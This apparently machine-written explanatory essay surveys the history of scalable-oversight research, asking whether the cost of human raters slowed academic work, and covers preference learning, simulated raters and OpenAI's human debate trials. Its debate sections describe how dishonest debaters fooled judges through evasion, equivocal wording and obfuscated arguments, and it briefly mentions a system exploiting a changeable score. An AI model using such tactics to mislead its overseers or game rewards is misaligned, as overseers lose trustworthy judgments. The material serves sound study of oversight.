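# The Cost of Human-Feedback Experiments as an Explanation for Slow Academic Uptake of Scalable Oversight

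## The claim that cost kept universities out of scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people lack the time or knowledge to check fully. It is part of AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. The problem arises because developers train many systems on human feedback. People rate, compare or judge a system's outputs, and the system learns to produce what they approve of. This works only as long as people can tell good work from bad. Researchers named the problem in 2016, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have since run some of its best-known experiments. University researchers appear to have taken it up more slowly than adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make an AI system fail.

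One explanation for the difference is the cost of paying participants. A student working on adversarial robustness often needs only a public image dataset and a trained model, whereas an oversight experiment may need dozens of people to read, argue and judge for hours, and to repeat the work if the first design is flawed. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on there having been a shortfall in academic work on oversight, and the evidence for that is weaker than one might expect.

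### Two meanings of the term

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed scalable oversight as one of five practical problems about accidents in machine learning. The problem arises when a designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way to evaluate it, but evaluating it often is impractical. In the paper's running example, the true test of an office-cleaning robot's work might be how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, which nobody can do for every training example. The robot therefore has to learn mostly from signals that are easy to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the research question is how to get the most out of a "limited oversight budget".

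Amodei and colleagues also proposed a more formal version of the problem, called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the semi-supervised version, it sees that reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but researchers score it on all of them. Experimenters can create this situation by hiding the reward from the system on most attempts, and the first experiments they proposed, on simple control tasks and Atari games, needed no paid raters.

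By 2022 the usual meaning of "scalable oversight" had shifted. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) likewise describes techniques for supervising models more capable or knowledgeable than the supervisor. Some writers keep both senses. *Technical AI Safety Research Taxonomy Attempt (2025)*, by a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, covers any case where directly evaluating outputs is impossible, impractical or both.

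This shift affects what experiments cost. If the supervisor lacks only time, a program that occasionally reveals a known score can replace the person. If the supervisor lacks knowledge, the experimenter needs people who lack that knowledge, as well as experts or a trustworthy answer key to check whether those people ended up right. Scalable oversight in the 2016 sense studied how to economise on human judgment because it was expensive, so it should have suited poorly funded laboratories.

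### The people and the protocols

A rater is a person paid to score or compare a system's outputs. In a typical task, the rater reads two summaries of the same text and picks the better one.

A judge is a person or language model that decides which answer to a question is right after seeing arguments or getting help from others.

In debate, two debaters defend opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers hope that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one when an informed opponent is looking for mistakes.

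Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. If judges do no better with debate than with consultancy, adding a second debater is not worth the effort.

Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. It uses a model that is better at some task than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to match the experts' answers with help from the model but not from the experts.

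### What the cost explanation says, and who says it

The strong form of the explanation is that, from 2016 on, university groups would have run far more scalable oversight experiments if raters, debaters and judges had been much cheaper and everything else had stayed the same. A weaker form is that cost only made the experiments smaller or led researchers to choose designs with fewer people. The weaker form is much easier to believe, but it would not explain why a whole research area stayed small.

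Several writers have commented on how little work there was, but they gave reasons other than cost. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 that there had been "relatively little empirical work to date". They said the work was difficult because the systems of the day did not yet broadly exceed human abilities, which often made oversight techniques unnecessary as well as cumbersome. Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2021 that the kind of work she had in mind had only just become possible, and mostly only in industry laboratories. Until about 2019, she said, researchers had no access to models that could exceed human performance on tasks without a clear-cut score. She also noted that few organisations offered jobs doing such work. She listed dealing with human contractors as part of the job, but not as an obstacle.

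The lack of complaints about rater costs in Bowman's paper is weak evidence against the cost explanation, because he and nearly all of his co-authors worked at Anthropic, which could hire raters when it liked. Still, the explanation is best treated as a hypothesis that follows naturally from the design of the experiments, since the field has not established it.

### How much work there was

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct statement about uptake. It says that scalable oversight had gained significant traction among "effective altruist AI researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic" but had seen limited engagement from the wider AI research community. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The paper offers its statement about uptake as sociological context and gives no count or cause.

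They also criticized the area. They tested dozens of models and found that scores on GPQA and QuALITY, two question sets common in oversight experiments, had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% with general ability. They concluded that much oversight research amounted to general capability research. That conclusion goes too far, because the correlations are based on how well models answer the questions on their own, while an oversight experiment tests whether a judge does better with help than without it. But the criticism suggests that some outsiders may also have stayed away because they doubted the area was about safety at all.

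Counts of papers give a somewhat firmer picture. For *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, published on the forum LessWrong in 2026, a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. It classed 2,328 of them as AI safety and sorted those by topic:

| Topic | Papers, 2019 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|
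| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 |
| Red-teaming | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 |
| Monitoring | 53 |
| Control | 9 |

Scalable oversight is a little over half the size of adversarial robustness. It is also about three times the size of either dangerous-capability evaluations or monitoring, two younger areas that often don't need paid judges. If the cost of paying raters largely determined the size of a research area, scalable oversight would probably not be so much larger than these two.

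The gap with robustness is almost certainly wider than the table suggests, because the classifier probably put much ordinary robustness research in a separate category for general reliability work. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a much larger collection of scholarly literature and grouped papers by their citation links. They found three robustness clusters containing 6,154 papers in total. These clusters held almost nothing before 2014, grew slowly from about 2015 and grew rapidly from around 2017, soon after two papers from 2014 and 2015 had introduced adversarial examples. They also searched for "scalable supervision", under the heading of reward learning, but none of the clusters they kept centres on it. They found 4,039 papers under that heading, mostly about robots that learn from people. So research that relied on human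 participants could certainly grow large, at least where a few demonstrations were enough.

According to the yearly totals in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the three conferences accepted nine safety papers of any kind in 2019 and 105 from 2020 to 2022. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic in 2020 to 2022, so at most 52 of those 105 papers were about scalable oversight. At least 103 of the 164 oversight papers therefore date from 2023 or later, and the true number may well be higher.

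Work on scalable oversight seems to have started small and then grown, rather than stopping after it began. AI safety as a whole grew rapidly over the same period, from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Three quarters of the safety papers in the count date from 2025 and 2026, after Ren and colleagues made their remark, so engagement may be different now from what it was in 2024.

Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with retrievable full text, about 600 had a verified link to one of the safety organisations or funders on the study's list. Google DeepMind appeared on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The share of papers with any such link fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026, so most of the recent growth came from outside the dedicated safety organisations. These figures cover safety research as a whole, so they cannot confirm or refute what Ren and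 colleagues said about scalable oversight. They also leave out workshop papers and preprints, where much safety research appears.

Grant data do not fit the pattern the cost explanation would predict. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) compared grants with keyword counts of preprints and found that grant money ran ahead of papers in scalable oversight, while papers ran ahead of grant money by a factor of about 37 in interpretability. The comparison is crude and does not separate grants to universities from other grants, so university groups may still have been short of money. In the same data, preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Researchers were clearly not put off by the subject of human feedback, though many of the later papers probably reused comparisons that someone else had paid for.

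### The bill

To test the cost explanation one needs to know what an experiment costs, and published papers seldom give a total. It is usually possible to estimate one from the design:

cost = questions × conditions × judgments per question × hours per judgment × hourly wage × (1 + platform fee) + setup cost

A hypothetical experiment compares two conditions, debate and consultancy, on 100 questions. Because a single judge's verdict is noisy, each question gets three judgments in each condition, for a total of 600. If each judgment takes half an hour, the judges work 300 hours and earn $6,000 at $20 an hour. The online platform that supplies them adds a 20% fee, which raises the cost to $7,200. Setup costs, such as pilots, the interface, recruitment and staff time, don't grow with the number of judgments. If they come to $5,000, the experiment costs $12,200.

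The marginal cost, or the cost of one more judgment, is $12 in this example, but it depends heavily on who does the arguing. "Hours per judgment" has to include all the paid time behind a verdict, so if human debaters and advisers add an average of one hour to each judgment, the time triples and the total rises to $26,600. If language models write the arguments, that extra hour disappears. If a language model also does the judging, almost all of the per-judgment labor cost disappears, leaving the setup cost and a charge for running the models.

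The formula covers a single run. A group that needs four full runs to get the design right pays the $7,200 four times and spends $33,800 in total, even if it never rebuilds its interface. This may be the most serious version of the cost worry, since most early designs for studying a new problem fail. The formula leaves out the computing needed to train a model, which could be a large expense but is not a cost of human feedback.

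### What each explanation predicts

If the cost of human feedback was decisive, cheap versions of the research should have spread early, with universities prominent in the work, and expensive versions should have appeared only at rich organisations. Research should also grow when prices fall, first when crowdworkers (people hired online for short paid tasks) replace more expensive participants, and again when language models take over the judging.

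The second prediction is a weak test on its own, because the organisations with money for raters also had the strongest models and the most engineers. The third needs a comparison, because nearly every topic in AI safety grew after 2023. Growth in scalable oversight supports the cost explanation only if it outpaced growth in other topics, or if the new papers are mainly of the kind that had become cheap to produce.

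If missing datasets were the decisive obstacle, the release of a suitable question set should lead university groups to produce work that uses it, even while human judges cost as much as before. This explanation overlaps with the one based on cost, because writing hard questions with reliable answers is itself expensive human labour. But one group can pay for a question set once and share it with everybody, whereas every group that wants human verdicts on a new protocol has to pay for its own.

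Other explanations can be tested too. If models were too weak, even well-funded experiments before about 2020 should have had to use people in place of models, or should have produced little. If prestige or incentives were the problem, academics should have neglected cheap experiments as well as expensive ones. Toner and Acharya, for example, suggest that the perceived prestige of adversarial examples may have drawn attention away from related problems. The years from 2016 to 2021 are especially informative because a researcher could already study the 2016 version of the problem with a simulated rater (a program that answers comparison questions from a known score) at a marginal cost close to zero.

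## Game and robot experiments with cheap or simulated raters, 2016 to 2021

Amodei and colleagues suggested starting experiments on scalable oversight with two standard exercises, balancing a pole on a simulated cart and swinging up a simulated pendulum. The experimenter would reveal the reward on a random 10% of episodes, or complete attempts, and check whether the system learned nearly as quickly as it would if it saw the reward every time. They wrote that success "should be quite likely", because the reward in such tasks is very simple. Atari games would come next, followed by a task with a more complicated reward. They imagined a person supplying the rewards only at this last stage, and only if the system could learn from very few of them.

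### Learning from a few visible rewards

In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the formal version of the problem, the system sees rewards on only some episodes. The obvious solution is to ignore the rest, but a system that sees rewards on 10% of episodes then needs roughly ten times as many episodes. The research problem is to learn something from the other 90%. For example, a system can train a model to predict the reward from what happened in an episode, and use its predictions where the reward is missing. It can also use every episode to learn how its surroundings respond to its actions, which requires no reward.

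An Atari game shows its score on the screen, so a system might need only a few true rewards to learn that the displayed score is a good guide to them. Amodei and colleagues saw that this setup could test safety as well as efficiency. The experimenter could give the system a way to change the displayed score without changing the real one, and see whether the system used it.

They thought the active version of the problem was the most interesting. Here the system chooses which rewards to see. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, gave each look a price. They had first presented the work at a workshop in 2016, and most of them worked at universities, in Montreal and Oxford. In their simplest setting, a system chooses repeatedly among several options with unknown average payoffs, and sees a payoff only if it pays a query cost c. It tries to minimise its regret,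 which is its total shortfall against always choosing the best option without looking:

regret = sum over all rounds of (best average payoff − payoff received + c if it looked)

Deciding when to look is hard even in tiny problems. Looking never brings a net gain in the round when it happens, and one more observation seldom changes which option seems best, so a system that plans only one step ahead stops looking too early. An exact solution must cover every state of knowledge the system might reach. For K options with rewards of 0 or 1 over n rounds, the number of such states grows as n^(2K). One of the paper's experiments had six options and 10,000 rounds, for which n^(2K) is 10^48.

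Krueger and colleagues used a rule of thumb instead. The system estimates how many consecutive queries it would need to change which option it rates best, and queries only if their total cost is small compared with the expected loss from committing now. This rule never quite beat the other methods they tried, but it handled different query costs better. They also tested related methods in worlds of about ten to sixteen positions. Schulze and Evans (2018) continued this work at Oxford in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, still in very small worlds. They cited the human labour needed to construct rewards as a reason for studying the problem, so the cost of feedback led at least these two academics to work on it.

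In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) at Berkeley, one of whom was also at OpenAI, used simulated robots to study a variant of the problem in which the reward is available in some situations but not in others. For example, engineers can score a self-driving car on a closed course but not on every public road. Their system first learned the task where it could see the reward, then treated its own successful behaviour as demonstrations. In new situations without the reward, it alternated between inferring a reward that would explain those demonstrations and improving its behaviour under that inferred reward.

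The success rates below cover a wide range of conditions, including ones where the system never saw a reward.

| Task | Trained only where the reward was visible | Finn and colleagues' method | Trained with the true reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering around an obstacle | 65% | 79% | 36% |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 75% | 98% | 80% |
| Reaching, using camera images | 69% | 92% | 100% |
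| Jumping over a wall | 56% | 79% | 86% |

The method beat ordinary training on all four tasks, and on two of them it also beat training with the true reward. Finn and colleagues attributed this to the inferred reward giving the system better guidance along the way. The results were a promising start, though they rest on few repetitions (three for most of the tasks). No rater took part in the experiments.

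### Why so little followed

Few direct follow-ups seem to have appeared, and the price of raters cannot be the reason. The connection to safety was not obscure either. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on risks from powerful technologies, included the work of Finn and colleagues in its review of a major 2016 machine-learning conference and described it as addressing the scalable oversight problem.

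One possible reason is that the problem had no moderately difficult version on which a student could make steady progress and compare results with other people's. The version with random rewards on simple tasks looked easy enough that its proposers expected it to work, while the active version was intractable even with a handful of options.

Some of the work may also have gone on under other names. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* noted that progress on semi-supervised reinforcement learning would be useful regardless of safety. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020), for example, aims to use as few human reward annotations as possible when training systems from a fixed log of past behaviour, in areas such as robotics and healthcare. This is very close to the problem *Concrete Problems* posed in 2016, but a search for "scalable oversight" might well miss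 the paper.

Probably the most important reason is that in 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind found a way to use real people cheaply. After that, experimenters had less reason to hide a reward they already had.

### Learning from comparisons of short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, started from the observation that nobody could afford to have a person score everything a learning system does. Such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their solution was to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer, and to let the system learn from that model's scores. Three processes run at the same time:

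1. The system plays the game or controls the robot, and learns to get a high score from the reward model.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call a tie, or say that the clips are impossible to compare, in which case the program discards the pair.
3. The reward model adjusts its scores to fit all the choices collected so far.

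The third step uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for ranking things from paired comparisons. Let R1 be the sum of the reward model's scores over the first clip, and R2 the sum over the second. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is then

P(first clip preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

If the totals are 2 and 1, the formula gives the option with the higher total about a 73% chance of being chosen. If they are equal, each option has a 50% chance. Chess ratings similarly convert a difference in rating into a chance of winning. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that the rater answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71%. Without this allowance, an accidental choice on an obvious pair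 would count as strong evidence.

Christiano and colleagues also tried to avoid wasting the raters' time. They trained three reward models on different random samples of the raters' choices and averaged the models' scores. To pick the next questions, the program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those on which the three models disagreed most. This was a crude substitute for calculating how useful each answer would be, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. They cited the 2016 version of Krueger's paper for that calculation, which they left to future work.

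The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Raters supplied 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. Most raters were contractors who knew nothing about the method. They averaged three to five seconds per comparison, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

With 700 comparisons, the system came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on all the robot tasks. The results on Atari were more mixed. On the racing game Enduro, human feedback led to better play than the true score did, because raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car, while the game gives points only for passing one. On Qbert, the system never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The system also learned behaviours for which no reward existed. A simulated one-legged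 robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which one of the authors made in less than an hour.

### Thirty-six dollars of labour

Christiano and colleagues published a rough estimate of what one Atari experiment cost, and few later papers on oversight have done the same. About 5,000 comparisons took five hours of labour, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing cost about $25, for a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons much further would gain little, since the labour already cost about as much as the computing.

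The labour for the whole study can't have been expensive either. One human-rated run on each of the eight robot tasks and seven games takes 44,100 comparisons, or 37 to 61 hours at three to five seconds each. That labour would cost less than $450 at the minimum wage. At the illustrative rate of $20 an hour plus a 20% platform fee used earlier, it would still cost less than $1,500, which a university group able to fund a conference trip could have paid.

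The setup cost is harder to estimate and may well have been larger. The team had to build a website that served fresh clips while the system was learning, and write instructions for every game and robot. Contractors booked time slots in a shared spreadsheet, played each Atari game for five minutes before rating it, and messaged a team member if the server ran out of clips for more than a couple of minutes. One contractor departed from the schedule, which made the learning curve for a hopping robot visibly uneven. One of the authors rated two of the robot tasks "due to time constraints".

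The number of repetitions also suggests that organising people was more of a burden than paying them. The results with human raters come from a single run per task. The team also used a simulated rater that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and repeated those experiments five times on the robot tasks and three times on Atari. OpenAI and DeepMind could have afforded a few more payments of $36, but a simulated rater answers immediately and at any hour, which matters a lot when researchers are still changing the design.

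### Why labels from the start of training were not enough

The simulated rater also made it practical to test which parts of the method mattered. Christiano and colleagues removed one part at a time and reran the experiments with simulated labels. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of spreading them out, and the results were poor.

A reward model trained only on early clips can fail because the system's behaviour changes as it learns. Early clips show an almost random player, so the model learns only part of the true reward. As the system gets better at earning that partial reward, it reaches situations that were not in the model's training clips. On Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A person who saw one of those rallies could have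 corrected the model with a few choices, but this version of the experiment did not collect choices on later clips.

Researchers in adversarial robustness could share a dataset of labelled images for years. A group using the 2017 design could not train on another group's comparisons in the same way, because its own system would soon behave differently from the one in the clips. Every group that wanted human feedback therefore had to find its own raters or simulate them.

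The test used labels from the beginning of training, when the system was at its worst, so it provides little evidence about a large collection of clips from players of every standard. Researchers can also avoid the problem by training the system entirely on recorded behaviour, as in the later work on logged data. But neither alternative was ready to use in 2017.

Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) described the same difficulty in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey written at the University of Texas at Austin. They noted that researchers generally collect their own human data and that this is often expensive. They recommended shared benchmark datasets, which would save effort and make comparisons between methods fairer, but pointed out that such datasets could not supply feedback that depends on how the system's behaviour changes during learning. The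 survey is some of the clearest support for the cost explanation in the academic writing of the period, although it proposed shared data and did not ask for larger budgets.

### University work with live trainers

University researchers had already been training systems with live human feedback for years. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, a co-author of the Texas survey, introduced a method called TAMER in 2008. In TAMER, a person watches a system and signals approval or disapproval. The system learns to predict these signals and chooses the action with the highest predicted approval. A later method, COACH, treats feedback as a comment on how an action compares with the system's usual behaviour. This fits how people train, since they tend to stop praising something once the system does it reliably.

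*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019), from Stanford and Brown, adapted COACH to large neural networks. The resulting method, Deep COACH, learned two Minecraft tasks directly from the screen image. It learned to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room and to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. The trainer pressed a key for good or bad, and the system made the actions leading up to that moment more or less likely. The network had first learned to compress 10,000 images of the room, so the trainer did not have to teach it to interpret images.

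Both tasks took fewer than 100 feedback signals and 10 to 15 minutes of training. With five repetitions of the first task and three of the second, the whole study probably took no more than a few working days of a trainer's time. But the trainers were two of the authors, who knew how the algorithm worked and had slowed the game down to give themselves time to react. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with ordinary users to future work. Using oneself as the rater is a sensible way to keep costs down and is good enough to show that a method can work, but it would be useless for testing whether uninformed people can supervise a system.

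Other university groups used no human raters for their comparisons. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) complained that the 2017 method needed thousands of human choices, which took a long time and might tire raters into making mistakes. They let the rater say how strongly they preferred a clip, and trained a second program to predict some of the answers, which reduced the human input by up to 30%. But they generated the preferences with a simulated rater, so they paid no raters in their own experiments. It is hard to say how much a 30% saving would be worth in practice, though on the $36 bill it would be about $11.

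### Simulated raters as a shared benchmark

Researchers who could not share a dataset could still share a program that answers questions in place of human raters. Christiano and colleagues had already shown that this substitution was reasonable for games and robots. On the robot tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on one task where they were more useful. On most of the Atari games, human comparisons did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse.

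Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, turned the idea into a standard benchmark at Berkeley. They wrote that the lack of one made progress hard to measure, and that relying on real people would be "prohibitive" because it would take too long to evaluate new algorithms. Earlier studies had mostly used a simulated rater that never made a mistake. B-Pref offers six, each with at most one human weakness:

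| Simulated rater | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, so it often gets close calls wrong |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if neither clip shows enough good behaviour |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

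Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, an updated version of the 2017 method and the newer PEBBLE, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE did better in most cases. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal raters, but often did badly with raters that gave wrong answers. On a four-legged walking task, asking about the clips where the reward model was least certain worked better than asking about random clips. Christiano and colleagues had found that a similar strategy sometimes made performance worse. Both results may be right because the two studies used different algorithms and tasks, and a common benchmark is meant to help settle such questions.

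All of this ran on a single graphics processor. The main comparison took 80 runs, covering two algorithms and four tasks with ten repetitions each. If each run had used 2,000 comparisons, as one of the walking experiments did, human raters spending four seconds on each would have worked for about 178 hours and cost around $4,300, again at $20 an hour plus a 20% fee. That is a noticeable but not impossible sum for a university group. Waiting for 178 hours of human answers after every change to an algorithm would be a much bigger problem. This fits Lee and colleagues' objection to real raters, which was about speed.

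B-Pref stayed in use. *RIME* (2024), which deals with learning from unreliable preferences, adopted the same kinds of simulated rater, including the one that makes random mistakes. So a shared resource led to further work on a weakness it had revealed, much as the dataset explanation predicts. The cost of human feedback cannot explain why B-Pref arrived only in 2021, because the benchmark required no paid raters and the 2017 study had already used the simplest kind of simulated rater. A smaller test suite had appeared in 2020, but it covered only simple diagnostic tasks.

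### Tasks that raters could judge in seconds

The low cost of these experiments depended on raters being able to see the right answer almost immediately, which also limits what researchers can learn from them about oversight. Contractors were told that one robot should move to the right as fast as possible, and for Breakout they were told to look for the paddle hitting the ball and for blocks disappearing. A person who can judge this in four seconds doesn't need help from a debater or an assistant.

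Christiano and colleagues removed a part of the reward that raters could not have judged. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques (strong turning forces at the joints), which are invisible in a video clip, so the team dropped the penalty. That was a fair decision in a study of whether systems can learn from preferences. But later researchers in scalable oversight worry about exactly this kind of situation, in which a system's faults do not show in the evidence given to the rater.

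Simulated raters have the same limitation in a stronger form, because the program computes its answers from the true reward. If a simulated rater gives the wrong answer at random 10% of the time, collecting more comparisons will tend to cancel out the errors. But a person who does not understand the task may make the same error every time, and collecting more of their answers will only reinforce it. The Myopic rater does err consistently, but the experimenter chose the error in advance.

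These studies therefore tested the 2016 version of the problem, in which the supervisor lacks time. Academics did a fair amount of work on that version, if we count papers about preferences and human feedback in reinforcement learning, and raters' wages were at most a minor obstacle. Experiments on the later version, in which the supervisor lacks knowledge, had no equally cheap substitute for human judges. To simulate a judge who knows less than the debaters, an experimenter would have to specify which false arguments the judge will believe, which is what the experiment is supposed to find out.

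## Human debate and task-decomposition trials at OpenAI and Ought, 2018 to 2020

To learn which false arguments people will believe, researchers have to test the arguments on people. In the first debate experiments, people also played the AI systems, because the language models of 2018 could not sustain an argument or break a hard question into easier ones. A debate therefore required three people, and a decomposition trial could require dozens at once. OpenAI ran the debates described here, and Ought, a small research nonprofit, ran the decomposition trial.

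### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two copies of a system argue with each other and learn from a person's verdicts.

Counting prime numbers shows why the honest copy might have the advantage. Suppose a liar claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The opponent asks how many are in each half of the range, and the liar has to inflate one of the two counts. The opponent picks that half and asks again, until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. For a range of a million numbers, this takes about 20 steps. In theory, with perfect players, a judge with limited time can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would need.

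The paper's only measured experiment involved no people. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, claimed different digits and took turns revealing one pixel each. A search program played both debaters, trying 10,000 continuations before every move. The honest debater got credit for an image only if it could beat all nine possible false answers.

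| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar free to change the lie | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped the judge a lot when the dishonest debater had to commit to an answer in advance. But the results are very weak evidence about human judges, because the debaters presented pixels, which can't be misleadingly worded, to a classifier, which doesn't get confused or charmed. The experiment did show that researchers could study the logic of the game while paying only for some computing.

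Irving and colleagues built a website for human debates in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge sees a blank screen. The debaters can talk, draw rectangles and reveal one pixel each. In informal play the honest debater usually won, but the team did not report the number of games or a success rate. OpenAI opened the website to the public and announced it in a 2018 blog post, *AI safety via debate*. Another group could have run the formal experiment using little more than the players' time.

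In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) said they were wary of running a full version of the picture debate experiment without more careful design. They gave the example of a judge who asks both players to name as many details of the picture as they can in 15 seconds. This is easy for the honest player and hard for a human liar, but it might not be hard for a lying AI system.

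### What Irving and Askell expected people to cost

Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to run debates with people as the two debaters and the judge. Such experiments need no expertise in machine learning, so a psychology department could have taken them up. Irving and Askell did not compare the dollar cost with that of a machine-learning experiment, though they called people "slow and expensive relative to computers on many tasks". They also thought that expert debaters might be hard or expensive to find, and suggested that a well-funded field could pay them or make the debates interesting enough to attract volunteers.

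They also worried about the cost of training debaters. A clumsy liar makes the judge seem more accurate than they are, so the experimenter has to train the debaters before the verdicts mean much. Changing the task can then mean finding new debaters or retraining the old ones, so every redesign repeats part of the setup cost in the cost formula.

In a 2018 talk, Askell said that teaching an AI system human values might take millions to tens of millions of short human interactions. If each took one minute, at the illustrative rate of $20 an hour plus a 20% fee, a million interactions would cost $400,000 and ten million would cost $4 million. That estimate is for training a real system, whereas an experiment on whether judges can spot a liar might need only a few hundred verdicts.

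OpenAI staff also tried a few expert debates on theoretical computer science. In one, even the layperson who sat with the debaters believed the liar, because the honest debater never noticed a misunderstanding about the question. In a second debate, on quantum computing, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it picked the honest side. The debaters could not take back moves in the second debate because an earlier debate that allowed it had taken many hours.

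### The physics debates

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a more sustained attempt at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The debaters were team members and contractors who knew more physics than the judges. They argued about short, tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended a wrong one.

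The team had first planned to have debaters write statements of up to 350 characters and have many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks, judge the transcripts. It would compare the workers' accuracy with how well they guessed beforehand and how well they did after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even with "very smart and motivated judges" who spent about an hour on one. This is evidence against the cost explanation, because paying for better judges hadn't solved OpenAI's problem.

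The team then dropped the statistical comparisons and set a target of judges finding the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. By August 2020, judges had five minutes for the final round. The team began doing most of the testing internally, and in at least one debate Barnes played both sides. The published accounts give these time limits for judges, but no typical length for a whole debate.

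The team wrote each new set of rules to counter a trick that dishonest debaters had found. In free conversation, they could dodge questions and steer attention away from the weak point, so the team divided debates into rounds, each about one disputed claim from the round before. Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, one used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in some places and the ice plus the air in others, depending on which suited the argument. The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who doesn't know which answer will be convenient later. Human players, unlike AI systems, can't be copied, so they had to rewind the debate or bring in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

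In *Debate update*, published in December 2020, Barnes and Christiano listed seven faults in the debate game, with a new rule for each, and three practical problems of working with people. They did not report how many times they had rewritten the rules. Recruiting judges also took effort, because candidates had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

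### Obfuscated arguments

The series ended with a trick for which the team had no new rule. Suppose a liar wants to defend a false claim F. The liar picks a related statement A that neither debater can settle and that is about 50% likely to be true, and then argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these steps is false. If A is false, step 1 fails, and if A is true, step 2 fails because F is false. But the honest debater doesn't know which step is false and has to guess. The liar then defends the chosen step in the same way. After k rounds the full argument has 2^k small steps, only one of them false, and the honest debater has a 1/2^k chance of having guessed the way to it. After ten rounds that is about one in a thousand.

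An honest debater who cannot find the mistake in a long argument can still say that there must be one. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, and the judge has no obvious way to tell the two cases apart. The 2018 theoretical result avoided this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They turned to another approach, based on how AI systems generalise from data, and thought machine-learning experiments or theory would suit it better than human experiments.

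Barnes told Filan (2021) that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the physics work, and that the team had not robustly shown that people could win with obfuscated arguments. They had written some, looked them over and judged that the tactic would work with practice. When a reader of the December post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". The argument is logically convincing, but the team left a fairly obvious experiment to others.

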